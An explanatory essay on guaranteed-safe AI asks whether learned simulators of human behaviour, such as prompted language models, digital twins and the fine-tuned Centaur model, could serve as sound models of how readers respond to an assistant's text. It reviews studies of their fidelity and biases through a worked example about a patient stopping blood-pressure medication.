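# Learned simulators of human behavior as models of readers in AI safety proofs

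## What a safety proof needs from a model of the reader

Guaranteed-safe AI is a family of approaches that aim to give powerful AI systems a quantitative guarantee, ideally a mathematical proof, that they will stay within agreed limits of harm. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), which named the family, argues that testing alone cannot supply such a guarantee, because testers can miss a serious failure and because the situations a system meets after release differ from those in the tests. The paper notes that evaluators spent several months on ChatGPT, yet users bypassed its safeguards within a day of its release.

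Their alternative puts three components around the AI. The *world model* describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world. The *safety specification* defines mathematically which effects are acceptable. The *verifier* produces a checkable guarantee that the AI meets the specification relative to the world model. In the simplest arrangement, the AI proposes an output, the verifier computes the effects the world model predicts, and the output is released only if those effects stay within the specification.

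Nobody needs to understand the AI, since the guarantee depends on the other parts. Even an untrusted AI may write the proof. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, point out that finding a proof can be very hard but checking one is easy. A program of about 300 lines can check any proof in MetaMath, a formal language for mathematics.

A proof cannot repair a bad world model. If the model leaves out something that happens in the world, the system can do harm even when the proof has no mistakes.

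### When the output is text

Engineers already write world models by hand for aircraft controllers and some self-driving cars, where the surroundings are well understood. Writing one for a chatbot is harder because its output is text, which has no effect until someone reads it.

Suppose a user who takes a daily tablet for high blood pressure asks an AI assistant whether the tablet could be making them tired, and the assistant correctly says yes. One user calls the pharmacist to ask about a different dose, while another throws the tablets away. The same accurate answer leads the second user to the harmful outcome, stopping a medicine they need, and leads the first away from it.

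A check on the words alone would miss this. A verifier could prove that the assistant never writes "stop taking your tablets", and the second user would still have stopped. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that without a world model one can verify only relations between inputs and outputs, whereas safety usually concerns relations between inputs and outcomes. One of their examples is a chatbot that must never give "harmful" advice. They observe that whether advice turns out to be harmful depends on many facts about the world in complicated ways, and that people disagree about what counts as harm. Choosing one definite outcome, a user stopping a needed medicine, removes most of the disagreement, but whether that outcome occurs still depends on the reader.

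Worden (2026), a researcher at the Active Inference Institute, makes the same point in a draft paper, *AI and World Models*, which criticizes the habit of treating world models as something like physics engines. He argues that a world model that can veto an AI's outputs must also forecast the human social world, because much of the damage occurs there, and that it should include a theory of what the user will think about each response. He calls this a daunting research problem. A good physical theory has a clear range of validity, accounts for much data with few assumptions and predicts what happens next, and he thinks theories of human behavior mostly do none of these. Tegmark and Omohundro are more optimistic, and assert that social systems, like physical and digital ones, allow precise formal models. Worden's fallback is a modest theory that spreads its probability over many outcomes,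 which makes the system block more outputs. His paper contains no experiment on readers, so his case rests on the general record of the social sciences. It leaves open how far a narrow question such as "will this person stop taking the tablet?" shares their difficulties.

The object that the proof needs can be written down. In the notation of Dalrymple and colleagues a world model is a function

m : S × A → P(Δ(O × S)).

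It takes a state of the world from S and an action of the AI from A. It returns a set (P) of probability distributions (Δ) over what the AI observes next (O) and the next state. A *reader model* is the part of m that covers the person. The action is now a text x, and the state s holds whatever about the reader bears on their response: what they believe about the tablet, how far they trust the assistant, whether they are still taking it. The model is then a map

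K(s' | s, x),

the probability that a reader in state s who reads x moves to state s'. A specification for the medicine example might demand K(stopped | s, x) ≤ 0.01 for every state s in which the user needs the tablet. (The one percent is for illustration only.) The verifier's job is to establish that inequality for the proposed answer, or to refuse the answer.

Their paper also sketches a formal definition of harm, and applying it takes more than a forecast of what readers will do. Each outcome has a utility between 0 and 1, and the default utility is the normal level for that situation. An event causes harm if it leads to an outcome below the default and some alternative event would have led to a better one. Suppose that 5 users in 100 stop after the original answer, and that 5 in 100 also stop after a version that adds a line about ringing the pharmacist. If they are the same five people,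 leaving out the line harmed nobody. If they are different people, the original answer harmed five who would have been fine with the other version. K predicts 5 percent for both versions in either case, so it cannot distinguish the two cases. A plain limit on the chance of stopping avoids this problem, but it also counts people who would have stopped anyway.

### Six levels of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues rank ways of building a world model by how much safety each would provide if it worked. The right-hand column applies their ranking to models of readers.

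| Level | World model | Counterpart for readers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions about the world stay implicit in the training data and the system's design | An assistant trained to be helpful, with no separate check |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | A language model that imitates readers |
| 2 | A machine-learned generator of probabilistic causal models, which people test by seeing whether it gives enough credence to specific human-made models | A system that proposes and weighs explicit theories of how readers respond |
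| 3 | One or more probabilistic causal models that human experts have fully audited | A set of readable rules about readers that psychologists have checked throughout |
| 4 | Models formally verified as sound abstractions of physical laws | No candidate; it would mean deriving a reader's behavior from physics |
| 5 | No world model; the specification holds in every possible world | A rule about the words alone, true whoever reads them |

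A *learned simulator* is a reader model whose behavior comes from training on data rather than from hand-written rules. It is at Level 1 if nobody can interpret its internal workings. This includes language models prompted to answer as people and language models trained further on data from psychology experiments. More training data of the same kind does not move a model up a level.

Cognitive architectures, which are hand-built computer models of memory, attention and decision, could reach Level 3, and so could readable models found by machine learning. Either kind qualifies only once an expert has audited it, however readable it is.

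A developer might use different levels within one system, proving things about the software at Level 5 and about the user at Level 1. A guarantee about the medicine would then be no stronger than its Level 1 part.

### Sound models

A *sound* model may allow more behaviors than really occur, but it never leaves out one that does. Dalrymple and colleagues define the idea in a footnote. Let f : X → ΔX be the real dynamics on a set X of real states. Choose a smaller set A of abstract states (a different A from the set of actions above), a relation a : X → P(A) that links each real state to the abstract states standing for it, and abstract dynamics g : A → ΔA. The abstraction is sound if

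f ⨾ a ⪯ a ⨾ g,

where ⨾ means "and then" and ⪯ means, roughly, "stays within". Start from any real state. Let the world take its step and describe the result in abstract terms. That description must lie within what the abstract model permits when it starts from the description of the original state.

An example with two abstract states, *taking* and *stopped*, shows what this requires. Suppose every user reads the same answer x about tiredness. Nine in ten users are like Ana, whose doctor has told her plainly what happens to people who skip the tablet, and who has no chance of stopping after reading x. One in ten is like Ben, who never wanted the tablet and has a 5 percent chance of stopping after reading x. Both start in *taking*. Across all users, the chance of stopping is 0.5 percent.

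A simulator that has learned this average perfectly returns 0.5 percent for anyone in *taking*. The verifier approves x because 0.5 percent is below the 1 percent limit. The proof contains no error, but Ben faces five times the permitted risk. The model is unsound because it does not allow the step Ben actually takes.

A sound model of the same two states returns a range of 0 to 5 percent for the chance of stopping from *taking*. (The footnote's g returns a single distribution, but the full definition of m lets a world model return a set of them.) The verifier can now approve x only if the limit holds for every value in the range, so it rejects x. Splitting *taking* into one state for people like Ana and another for people like Ben would let the verifier approve x for Ana, but this helps only if the assistant can tell which of them is asking.

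A *nondeterministic* model gives a set of possible behaviors without assigning probabilities to them; for x it would return just {taking, stopped}. Such a model is easy to make sound, because one that returns both states for every text leaves nothing out. But that model also blocks every answer the assistant could give, including "please ring your pharmacist before you change anything". A useful sound model has to exclude some behaviors for some texts, and each exclusion is a claim about every reader the system will ever meet, including Ben, whether or not anyone has data on him.

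Soundness is also a goal in practical work. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds a programme to build tools for proofs of this kind, and its theory teams aim, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, to "soundly over approximate" a wide range of application domains. In November 2025 ARIA (2025) announced a turn from specialised AI systems to a broader toolkit, and it later moved the programme's applications mainly to cybersecurity. Much of what needs modelling there is software, which, unlike a reader, has an exact written definition to compare a model against.

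### Fidelity, inspectability and soundness

Three demands on a reader model follow from the framework, and each candidate has to face all of them.

*Fidelity* is how closely a simulator's responses match those of the people it simulates, on a stated measure. A simulator can do well on one measure and poorly on another, for example by matching the average answer of a thousand people but missing how widely their answers vary. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, if a world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy proven safe over n steps relative to that model should be safe in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at 1 percent, this lower bound is about 90 percent for a ten-step conversation and 37 percent for a hundred-step one. Here ε must bound the error on the texts the assistant actually sends, but developers have usually measured only the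 average error on a test set.

*Inspectability* means that experts can read the parts of a model, trace a prediction to an assumption and dispute that assumption. Dalrymple and colleagues want it so that people can trust that the world model is correct and can notice if an assumption stops holding while the system runs.

Worden states the demand in its strictest form. Suppose a program multiplies by looking up answers in an enormous table of unknown origin, and it passes 120 tests. Worden says we have learned about those 120 multiplications and nothing about the next one, because the only theory of the table is the table itself. He thinks neural networks, the kind of program behind language models, are in the same position, and he concludes that nobody should build a world model out of one. That would rule out every learned simulator at Level 1. But he overstates the case against testing.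 If testers draw their 120 multiplications at random from those the program will be given in use, 120 passes do put a limit on how often it will fail. That limit does not cover a user whose question comes from a different source, or who faces a text chosen because it leads to a wrong entry.

*Soundness* comes from the framework's definition of a guaranteed-safe system, which requires the world model to cover all future effects relevant to the specification and, where feasible, to err on the side of allowing too many.

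A model can meet some of these demands and fail others. The simulator that learned the 0.5 percent average has high fidelity on that measure but is unsound. The model that allows everything is sound and easy to inspect, but it predicts nothing. The rule "Readers do whatever the text tells them" is also easy to inspect, but it is false. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of people can be both interpretable and highly accurate, and suggest using nondeterminism to keep it interpretable.

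### Terms for learned simulators

Most learned simulators of people start from a language model, a neural network trained to predict how a text continues. A *base model* has had only that training. Given the opening of a forum post by a frightened patient, it produces a likely continuation in the same frightened tone. Many people in many different moods wrote its training text, which is the main reason to hope that it can imitate them.

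*Fine-tuning* is further training of a model on a smaller, chosen set of data. If the data are records of what participants chose in psychology experiments, the model should get better at predicting choices of that sort. Only data about people like Ben can show whether it also gets better at predicting what Ben does with his tablets.

*Post-training* is the later training that turns a base model into an assistant. Developers typically fine-tune the model on examples of good answers, then reward it for responses that human raters or automatic graders prefer. This is a concern for reader models because a system trained to be calm and well informed may stay that way when someone asks it to respond as Ben.

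Researchers score simulators in two ways. In *next-response prediction*, the simulator predicts a person's next response from their real past responses. The tester adds the person's real response to the record after each prediction, so a wrong prediction does not affect later ones. In *free-running simulation*, the simulator builds on its own earlier responses, so its errors carry forward. If it wrongly has Ben ring the pharmacist at the second turn, the rest of the simulation is based on that call. A high score on next-response prediction is therefore weak evidence of how accurate a free-running simulation will be.

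Which test matters depends on what the proof covers. A verifier that checks one answer at a time in a live conversation has the user's real messages, so next-response prediction is the closer match. A verifier that must approve weeks of conversation in advance has no messages yet, so the simulator has to generate the user's side of the conversation itself. If the test data are chat logs, neither test is likely to cover the event the specification is about, because a user who stops taking the tablet does so at home and may never tell the assistant.

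## Language models prompted to answer as people

The learned simulator that takes the least work to build is a language model used without further training. A researcher describes a person to the model and asks it to answer as that person would. Social scientists call the simulated answers of many such people a *silicon sample*. When the description comes from data about one real individual, they call the simulator a *digital twin*.

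### From a profile to a forecast

In the medicine example, the researcher would start by choosing a profile for each reader. A profile can hold a few demographic facts (age, sex, education, income), the transcript of an interview, or a person's answers to earlier questionnaires. Ben's might record that he is 58, left school at 16 and never wanted the tablet. The researcher puts the profile in the prompt, adds the assistant's answer about tiredness, and asks what Ben does next: carry on, ring the pharmacist or stop. Each call to the model gives one response, and repeated calls are supposed to show how much Ben's response could vary. To forecast a population, the researcher does this for N profiles and averages:

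p̂(y | x) = (1/N) Σᵢ p̂(y | sᵢ, x),

where sᵢ is the i-th profile, x is the text, y is a possible response and p̂ is the model's probability for it. The term inside the sum stands in for the K of a reader model, but the fit is loose. A profile replaces the reader's full state, and what the simulated reader claims he would do replaces what a real reader does.

*The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) examines four of the many other details the designer has to settle: which model to use, how much randomness (*temperature*) or reasoning effort to allow, how much demographic detail to include, and how to sample answers on a rating scale.

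Repeated calls are a poor way to measure variation. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that a post-trained model returned the more common option in all 200 calls when asked to draw one outcome per call from a distribution that splits 70/30 between two options. The same model gave the correct 70/30 split when asked to describe the distribution in a single call. Someone who asked a simulated Ben the tablet question 200 times could therefore see him stop zero times and wrongly conclude that the model estimates the risk as zero.

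### The first results

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022) introduced silicon sampling in *Out of One, Many*. They gave GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI, first-person backstories built from demographic facts and compared its answers with those of US survey respondents. They argued that such a model contains many biases rather than one, so the right backstory can elicit the attitudes of a particular group. They called this property *algorithmic fidelity* and reported compelling evidence for it in US politics.

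Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, gave the model much more information about each person by interviewing 1,052 people and building a simulation of each from the interview. The simulations matched people's answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running US questionnaire, 85 percent as accurately as the people matched their own answers two weeks later. For example, if people repeated their own answers 80 percent of the time, the simulations would match them 68 percent of the time.

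The results behind that average varied widely between questions. For how far people had moved from where they lived at 16, the simulated answers were right 75 percent of the time and had a correlation of 0.72 with the real ones. For government spending on space exploration, they were right 33 percent of the time and the correlation was 0.17. An interview about someone's life often reveals where they grew up, but their view on space spending usually has to be guessed.

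Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities*, point out that the survey questions and known experiments in such tests may have been in the model's training data. They also note that Park and colleagues computed correlations across questions for each person, while their own correlations run across people for each question. The difference matters for a reader model because some questions get high answers from almost everybody. A simulator that gave every person the national average could therefore correlate well with each of them across questions and still be unable to tell one person from another.

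### Nineteen new studies

Peng and colleagues, mostly at Columbia Business School, therefore tested twins on new material. More than 2,000 US adults had each answered over 500 questions on demographics, personality, cognitive ability, economic preferences and classic experiments on biased judgment, which took 145 minutes on average. To create each person's twin, the team put that person's answers, about 128,000 characters, into a prompt for OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Between April and June 2025 they ran 19 studies on about 1,800 of these people and then on their twins. Some studies replicated published work, and others were new or unpublished. The team fixed 164 outcomes in advance, such as how willing someone was to share an article or apply for a job. Scimex's *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors'* reports that *Science Advances* has published the results.

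The study scores accuracy as one minus the average gap between a person's answer and the twin's, as a fraction of the answer scale. It also tests the same model with less personal data to see what that data contributed.

| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| All 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
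| (Random answers, no model) | 0.629 | n/a |

An accuracy of 0.748 looks respectable beside the 0.817 that the same people reached when they repeated their own answers in an earlier study with different tasks. But the model got to 0.734 knowing nothing about anyone, and random answers got to 0.629. (The correlation of 0.080 with no personal data is above zero because participants sometimes saw different versions of a question, and the model responded to those differences.)

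Twins can score high on accuracy while predicting individual differences poorly, because most people answer near the middle of most scales and a guess near the middle is usually close. In a hypothetical example from Peng and colleagues, two people with similar demographics rate their feeling of lacking control at 2 and 4 out of 7. Twins given only the demographics answer 3 for both, and twins given the full data answer 3 and 5. Every answer is off by one point, but only the twins with the full data put the two people in the right order. On the actual question, the full data raised the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555 but accuracy only from 0.892 to 0.907.

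The effect is clearer for a yes-or-no event. In the group where 0.5 percent of users stop taking their tablets, a simulator that predicts that everyone will continue is 99.5 percent accurate but identifies none of the users who stop.

Peng and colleagues sort the errors into five distortions. Twins vary too little. Their answers had a smaller standard deviation than the human answers on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and the difference survived a strict correction for multiple tests on 140 of those. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average twin was 0.175 away from the model with no personal data and 0.252 away from the person it was supposed to copy. Twins' answers are also stereotyped. They were even closer to those of the model given only demographics, at a distance of 0.132, so most of the 500 answers moved the twins very little.

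The twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes, moderate politics and moderate religious attendance. They expressed more trust in other people and more comfort with technology than the real participants did, including more acceptance of hiring by algorithm. DAPLab, a Columbia lab that worked on the data set, reports that answers become more progressive as persona descriptions get more detailed. The twins were also too rational and too knowledgeable. They did not show the attraction effect, in which adding an inferior option makes a similar but better one more popular. They showed a strong default effect, the tendency to stay with a preselected option, in a well-known published experiment but not in a new design, which suggests the model had learned the research on the effect without acquiring the bias itself.

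Such a twin would be a poor stand-in for Ben because it can draw on information about what untreated high blood pressure does, which he may not know. Peng and colleagues also found lower correlations on questions where one answer is more socially acceptable, and whether you threw away your medicine is a question of that kind.

The researchers tried to improve the method by using other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and by changing the temperature. The best configuration, GPT-4.1 at temperature zero, raised the correlation to 0.232.

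### Averages and distributions

Even if simulators cannot reproduce individuals, they may still reproduce groups, and a specification written for a population would need only that. Their accuracy depends heavily on the question and on how much the prompt reveals about the group. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) collects several examples. In 57 surveys about personal-care products, a method that turned the model's free-text answers into ratings reproduced people's purchase rankings at about 90 percent of the reliability of repeated human surveys. In a recent round of the European Social Survey, the typical correlation between simulated and real country averages rose from −0.03 to 0.52 when the researchers added the country's name to the prompt.

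Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *SimBench*, put 20 data sets into one format and tested 45 models on them. The data come from more than 130 countries and cover moral dilemmas, economic choices, opinion surveys and personality questionnaires. Their measure starts from the *total variation distance* (TVD), the share of answers one would have to move to turn one distribution into another. The score is

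S = 100 × (1 − TVD(P, Q) / TVD(P, U)),

where P is the human distribution, Q is the model's and U spreads answers evenly over the options. A perfect match gets 100, and an even spread gets 0. (For numerical stability, the benchmark replaces the denominator with its average over a data set.) The best model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.80. That is roughly what a model would get if people split 80 to 20 on a question and it predicted 62 to 38. Ten of the 45 models scored below zero.

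Scores rose with the logarithm of model size, so each equal gain requires multiplying the size by the same factor. Extra reasoning time did not improve scores. Models had the most trouble answering as members of religious and ideological groups.

The models in *SimBench* date from 2025 or earlier. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) reports better results for averages with newer models. On 400 opinion-survey comparisons, Claude Opus 5.5, with a few examples in its prompt, had a total variation distance (TVD) of 0.0607 from the human distributions, meaning about six answers in a hundred were misplaced. It got the direction of differences between groups right 80.9 percent of the time, compared with 84.3 percent for a small simulator trained for the purpose, counting a prediction of no difference as half right. Much of this accuracy comes from matching the country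 as a whole. On questions held out of training, giving every group the national figure produced an error of 0.0556, against 0.0449 for the trained simulator. Newer models can also still differ from people, as *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) found when two ways of drawing samples from GPT 5.4 both diverged meaningfully from the human samples.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reliability in LLM-based Human Behavior Simulation*, tested how a simulation's reliability depends on the model, the share of each person's profile included in the prompt, and the number of simulated people. They ran eleven models on four tasks: party preference, attitudes to immigration, religious views, and reactions on Chinese social media to a company's stock market collapse.

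More profile data improved individual predictions with diminishing returns, and larger models generally gained more from it. Which facts went in mattered more than how many. The most informative fifth of the attributes held about half of the predictive information, so for Ben one line about why he never wanted the tablet could be worth more than pages on his income and region. (The researchers could rank the attributes only because they already had the real answers.)

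In 26 percent of the steps at which the researchers added profile data, individual accuracy improved while group accuracy got worse, or the reverse. On the immigration question, one such step made a large Qwen model right about more individuals but increased its overestimate of the share of people in the "quite good" category from 4 to 13 percentage points. Tuning a reader model on individual accuracy can therefore make its forecast for the population worse.

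The error in the group forecast stopped falling at around 50 to 100 simulated people, whereas the error of real human samples kept falling toward zero as the samples grew. A larger simulated sample reduces sampling noise but not the model's bias, so a wrong estimate can look precise.

Most of these tests use questionnaires, on which language models do relatively well. In *Imperfectly Imperfect*, Weatherhead, Belbasis and colleagues (2026) compared what simulated people say about themselves with how they reason and act. They gave the same tasks to 473 adults and to simulated populations from four models. On personality questionnaires, the simulated results were close to the human ones. On short puzzles with a tempting wrong answer (for example, how much dirt is in a hole three feet deep, wide and long?), under 10 percent of the real people got full marks. Every simulated person got full marks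 in all four runs of Claude Sonnet 4.6, including those whose profiles described them as unreflective. In the other models' runs, 49 to 85 percent did.

One of their tasks resembles the tablet example. Participants read about a medicine on which medical advice and social media posts conflict, and wrote what they would do. The simulated people consulted regulators and official guidance far more often than the real ones did. In six of the seven runs, 96 to 99 percent of them expressed worry, far above the human rate. They also more often postponed a decision until they had checked the claim. In five runs, profiles with more reflective personalities asked friends and family less often, whereas reflective people in the human sample asked them more often. This evidence is limited because language models classified the written answers and each person saw only one medical scenario. But the errors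 are worrying for a safety check, because a simulator of this kind would have Ben look up official advice before he did anything with his tablets.

### Why assistants are poor imitators

Developers aim for responsible, well-informed behavior when they turn a base model into an assistant, so post-training may make models less like the people they are prompted to simulate. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* using Psych-201, a collection of experiment transcripts from 208,021 participants who made about 25.9 million responses. Each transcript contains the instructions, everything the participant saw and each response in order. In one experiment, people judged whether words such as "seaplane" and "bunkpunk" exist in English. The researchers scored each model by the probability it gave to each real response, a form of next-response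 prediction.

Base models predicted people better than their post-trained versions in almost every comparison, across three families of models. The average drop in performance, in standard deviations (Cohen's d), was 0.11 for models trained to follow instructions, 0.14 for reasoning models and 0.07 for models trained to handle images. These effects are small, but the drop from instruction training grew from 0.02 to 0.16 between the Qwen2 and Qwen3.5 generations, even though the base models got better at predicting people.

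Post-trained models also give less varied answers, but Binz and colleagues argue that this does not explain the whole loss. If the models had only become more certain, their single most likely answer would be right at least as often as before, but it was right less often.

They also added participants' age, gender, nationality, education, clinical diagnoses and questionnaire scores to the prompt. This barely changed predictions (by between −0.02 and 0.02 standard deviations). Peng and colleagues got a higher correlation from personal data, but they used 500 answers per person and asked about new situations. In Psych-201 the model has already seen the person's earlier responses in the same experiment, which may leave little for a profile to add. A verifier in the middle of a long conversation would be in a similar position.

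Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, compared how well 120 pairs of base and post-trained models predicted 10,050 human decisions in games where people respond to each other over time. The games covered bargaining, persuasion, negotiation and repeated cooperation. In the persuasion game, a seller who profits from every sale sends messages about a product for 20 rounds, and the human buyer decides each time whether to believe them. Among pairs with usable predictions, the base model predicted people better than its post-trained counterpart in 213 of 235 comparisons.

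The base models' advantage disappears when there is no history of earlier rounds. In the first round of the persuasion game, post-trained models won 30 comparisons to 23, but from the second round on, base models won 31 to 8. Post-trained models also did better on games that people play only once (57 to 14) and on choices between lotteries (62 to 28). Shapira and colleagues attribute this to post-trained models being biased toward how people ought to behave. In a single, simple decision, people often behave roughly as the theory recommends. After several rounds they retaliate, bluff and lose trust, and human raters do not reward a model for behaving that way.

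They connect this to a formula for the best solution under a common form of post-training. The developer maximizes a reward r while penalizing departures from the base model π₀, and the optimal model is

π*(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Each response keeps its original probability, multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward. Suppose a base model correctly gives Ben a 5 percent chance of stopping his tablets, and raters prefer responses in which he doesn't, by a reward gap of 3β. The odds against stopping rise by a factor of e³, about 20, and the probability falls to 0.26 percent. (The gap is invented for illustration.) A verifier that relied on this model would then approve the answer for Ben.

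One weakness of the game data is that participants were playing against language models, although the researchers believe this mattered little because the players did not know it for certain. All 120 pairs are open models because the developers of the strongest closed models do not release base versions, which prevents outsiders from running the same comparison on them.

In *SimBench*, by contrast, large instruction-tuned models beat their base versions overall. Qwen2.5-72B scored 27.61 after instruction tuning and 13.34 before. However, *SimBench* asks single questions with no history, and Hu and colleagues had the tuned models state percentages, which worked much better than using the probabilities the models assigned to each answer. Even within *SimBench*, instruction tuning helped on questions where people mostly agree and hurt where they disagree. These results are consistent with the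 other studies if an assistant knows fairly well what people typically answer but is bad at behaving like a less typical person, particularly over several turns.

Further training does not always have this effect. Binz and colleagues found that Centaur, a model fine-tuned on psychology experiments, predicted people's behavior better than its base model did, even on tasks left out of its training.

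### What a verifier could take from a prompted model

A prompted model can supply a rough average for a broad population on a familiar kind of question, preferably by stating percentages. How rough the average can be depends on the limit in the specification. In the Columbia study, the twins' average answer was typically 0.35 standard deviations from the human average, which Peng and colleagues equate to the error from surveying roughly ten real people. If forecasts for the tablet were no better than that, they could not support a 1 percent limit. For example, even if each person had a 5 percent chance of stopping, there would be a 60 percent chance that nobody in a group of ten did.

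Part of the difficulty in predicting individuals lies in the profiles, so better language models alone may not solve it. Peng and colleagues trained a conventional machine-learning model on real answers to each of their questions, using the same 500 answers per person as input. Even when trained on 650 participants, its predictions for new people had a correlation below 0.29 with their actual answers, which means it explained less than 9 percent of the variation between them. The twins did about as well as that kind of model trained on 180 people, without anyone having to run the study first, which is a real achievement. But two hours of questions still leave most of the difference between readers unexplained. A reader model for Ben would therefore have to return a wide range of possible responses, whereas the prompted models return a narrower range than the one found among real people.

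## Language models fine-tuned on psychology experiments

Post-training pushes a language model toward answers that raters like. A developer who wants a simulator can instead train the model on records of what people did in psychology experiments, which are plentiful. The best-known result is Centaur, which Binz, Akata and colleagues introduced in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025). Some of the same researchers later compared base and post-trained models on Psych-201, a larger collection of such data.

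Centaur is meant to predict and simulate a person in any experiment that a researcher can describe in words. If it did so reliably, a verifier could describe Ben's situation as an experiment and get the probability that he stops taking his tablets.

### How Centaur learned from keypresses

The training data, Psych-101, come from 160 experiments in which 60,092 people made about 10.7 million choices. The researchers picked only experiments that had public records of every choice and that they could turn into text without losing much information. They wrote the text versions by hand. As in Psych-201, each transcript covers one participant's whole session.

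In one experiment, lottery N pays 4 points with 80 percent probability and lottery U always pays 3 points. The transcript describes the two lotteries and records which key the participant pressed, with a marker around the key. In other experiments, people choose repeatedly between slot machines, predict the weather from tarot cards, or pick the odd one out of three objects.

The researchers started from Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta with 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They left those numbers alone and added a small correction to each layer, a method called *low-rank adaptation*. A layer normally multiplies its input X by a large matrix W. With the correction, its output becomes

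Y = XW + αXL₁L₂,

where L₁ has only 8 columns, L₂ has only 8 rows, and α sets the strength of the correction. If a layer had 8,000 inputs and 8,000 outputs, W would hold 64 million numbers and the two small matrices together 128,000. Across the whole model, the new numbers came to 0.15 percent of the original ones. Centaur therefore keeps nearly everything Llama learned from ordinary text, and the training took about five days on one graphics processor.

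The researchers trained Centaur on full transcripts but computed the error only on the participants' responses. Otherwise, much of the training would have gone into predicting the wording of instructions. They also went through the data only once, because longer training led to overfitting, in which a model learns the quirks of its training data and predicts new cases less well.

### Negative log-likelihood

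The standard score for next-response prediction is the *negative log-likelihood*, or NLL:

NLL = −(1/T) Σₜ ln pₜ,

where T is the number of responses and pₜ is the probability the model gave to response t before seeing it. Zero is a perfect score, and higher is worse.

Suppose a participant makes three choices between two keys, and the model gave the keys they pressed probabilities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2. The losses, or negative log-likelihoods (NLL), are 0.22, 0.69 and 1.61 nats, and their average is 0.84. A model that always gave each key 50 percent would have scored better, at 0.69, because the first model made one confident mistake. An average NLL can be converted back into a typical probability by computing e to the power of minus the NLL, which for 0.84 gives 43 percent.

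Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on data from 90 percent of the participants in each experiment and tested it on the remaining 10 percent. They then tested it on experiments left out of training. They compared it with unmodified Llama and with cognitive models, which are small sets of equations that psychologists write for one type of task.

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Cognitive models |
|---|---|---|---|
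| New participants, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar task with a new cover story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Slot machines, three instead of two | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

On familiar experiments, Llama typically assigned a probability of 56 percent to the participant's real response, and Centaur, the fine-tuned version, assigned 64 percent. Fine-tuning improved this score in every experiment, and Centaur beat the cognitive models in all but one.

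One test of Centaur replaced the spaceships in a game called the *two-step task* with magic carpets and kept the rules. In the original game, a player picks one of two spaceships, each of which usually flies to a particular planet, and there picks an alien who may hand over treasure. Another test changed the structure of a task by using three slot machines, although the training data, Psych-101, includes games with more than three. Only the logical reasoning test covered a subject that the researchers had deliberately kept out of the training data. On that test, Centaur typically gave the participant's actual response a probability of about 19 percent, compared with 15 percent for Llama, so the training helped slightly, but the predictions were still poor.

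The comparison probably overstates Centaur's advantage over the cognitive models. Binz and colleagues fitted one set of parameters for all participants, whereas psychologists usually fit such a model to each person separately, as Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*. Centaur has no parameters for individuals either, but it can adapt to each person's earlier choices in the transcript. In the task with three slot machines, the cognitive model also had to use parameters from a game with two. The cognitive model's score of 0.98 is not far from the 1.10 that random guessing among three options would get.

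### Running without a human to follow

Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur in free-running simulation, on three tasks.

In the horizon task, players choose between two slot machines, and the number of choices left varies. Centaur's simulated players averaged 54.12 points and real players 52.78, and both explored the less familiar machine to a similar degree. In the two-step task, some people plan ahead using what they know about the spaceships, some repeat choices that were rewarded, and some do both. Centaur's simulated players showed the same range of strategies, which is more impressive given how little the digital twins in the Columbia study varied.

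The third task came from a study in which participants tried to predict another player's choices in four economic games. The other player was either a person or an artificial agent whose choices had matching statistics. Given the same task, Centaur correctly predicted the human players' choices 64 percent of the time and the artificial agents' choices 35 percent of the time. Real participants had shown the same pattern. The similarity matters because a simulator of people should have trouble where people do, whereas a general-purpose pattern finder might have predicted both equally well.

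Namazova and colleagues are much more critical, and they use a *reversal task* to illustrate the danger of relying on next-response prediction. One of two slot machines pays out 80 percent of the time and the other 20 percent, and after 50 trials they swap without warning. Suppose a model only repeats the previous choice with a fixed probability, say 99 percent. If a player stays with one machine, notices the change and switches once, the player's choices will match the model's most likely prediction on 98 of 99 transitions. The model's NLL is then below 0.06, which is an excellent score. But when the model generates its own choices, it switches at random about once in a hundred trials, whether or not the machines have swapped.

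On a task in which the machine that pays is swapped partway through, Centaur predicted the next response better than Llama did but adapted more weakly after the swap. In some runs it kept choosing the machine that no longer paid, and in others it chose each machine 40 to 60 percent of the time, as if it were ignoring the rewards. Llama's reversals were more realistic. The participants were simulated using a simple learning equation with fixed settings, so the result shows that Centaur departs from that equation. It is less certain how far Centaur departs from people, though people do reverse their choices within several trials.

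The horizon task used data from 31 people. People with six choices left try the less promising machine more often than people with one choice left, because they can still use what they learn. According to Namazova and colleagues, Centaur didn't show this effect, and it didn't make more good choices as the game went on, as people do. This contradicts Binz and colleagues, who reported that Centaur explored much as people do. The finding about points is easier to reconcile, because Binz and colleagues counted totals within 3 points of each other as equivalent, and the standard deviation among human players was 2.90. A simulated player can therefore earn a typical total while making choices that people typically wouldn't.

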